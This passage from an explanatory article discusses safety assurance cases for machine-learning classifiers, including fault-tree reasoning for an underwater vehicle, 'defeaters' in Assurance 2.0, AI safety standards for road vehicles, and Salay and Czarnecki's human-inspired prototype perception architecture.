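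Engineers must also explain in the case why that error rate is acceptable. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard, such as coming too close to an oil pipeline, and trace the events that could cause it. In one chain, the classifier mislabels an object and the vehicle then plans a bad path. A fault tree combines the probabilities of such events. If a collision requires both a wrong label and an independent failure of a backup sensor, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the combined probability is 1 in 100,000. Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable collision rate to the error rate the classifier must meet.

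Dong and colleagues propose deciding what is tolerable by comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but they acknowledge that records of human performance may be lacking. They also leave parts of their case undeveloped because some claims are hard to argue in general and need expert judgement. A neat diagram can make such a claim look as well supported as a proof. Doubts also add up across claims, so if three claims each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 15%.

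Another objection is that people who write a case to get a system approved have a reason to look for supporting evidence. To counter this, *Assurance 2.0*, an approach that Salako and Muhammad describe, requires them to explicitly address "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. For example, a defeater might be an image in region C that experts label differently from g.

Standards bodies have started to adapt these arguments to AI. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on building convincing safety claims for AI in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation. ANSI/UL 4600 gives a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims for autonomous systems.

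### Human-like concepts as evidence

An assurance case can also include evidence about how a network reaches its answers. Salay and Czarnecki (2022) propose such an argument, "evidence from alignment", in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*. Psychological research suggests that people often classify an object by comparing it with typical examples, or prototypes. Some networks also classify by similarity to stored prototypes. For example, a bird classifier may compare parts of a photograph with fragments of training images, and bird experts can check whether those fragments are characteristic of each species. If the network's prototypes are sound and it compares images with them as people do, there is reason to expect it to agree with people on new images.

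This could support the premise about experts where labels are scarce, but that depends on how the network measures similarity. A classifier might store a good picture of a crow and match it to a new photograph mainly by the colour of the sky. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge this weakness and say the evidence is mixed on whether networks can learn human judgements of similarity.

They also argue that appearance alone doesn't always determine the correct label. A cyclist is someone who rides a cycle, so a person walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian, even if the picture closely resembles one of a cyclist. No set of visual prototypes would handle all such cases. Their proposed system therefore combines a fast network with a slower program that reasons about concepts, and uses the slower program when the network's confidence is low and there is time.

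When there is no time, the network can return a set of labels instead of declining. Suppose it assigns a probability of 55% to "cyclist", 40% to "pedestrian" and 5% to "car". If these probabilities are accurate, the correct label is "cyclist" or "pedestrian" 95% of the time, and the vehicle can take an action that is safe in either case. The method fails if no such action exists. It also relies on accurate probabilities, which engineers would have to check against labelled examples.

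Salay and Czarnecki present a design without experiments, so they don't show that networks with human-like concepts make fewer errors on unfamiliar inputs. Even if such networks do, their similarity to humans doesn't by itself give a value for Pr(x in C and f ≠ h). An assessor could use the similarity to justify a more favourable prior, but would have to judge how strong that prior should be. A network that copied how people classify could also copy their mistakes. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want to reproduce human strategies only where they lead to correct answers. To identify those cases, engineers need a reference more reliable than the people being imitated.
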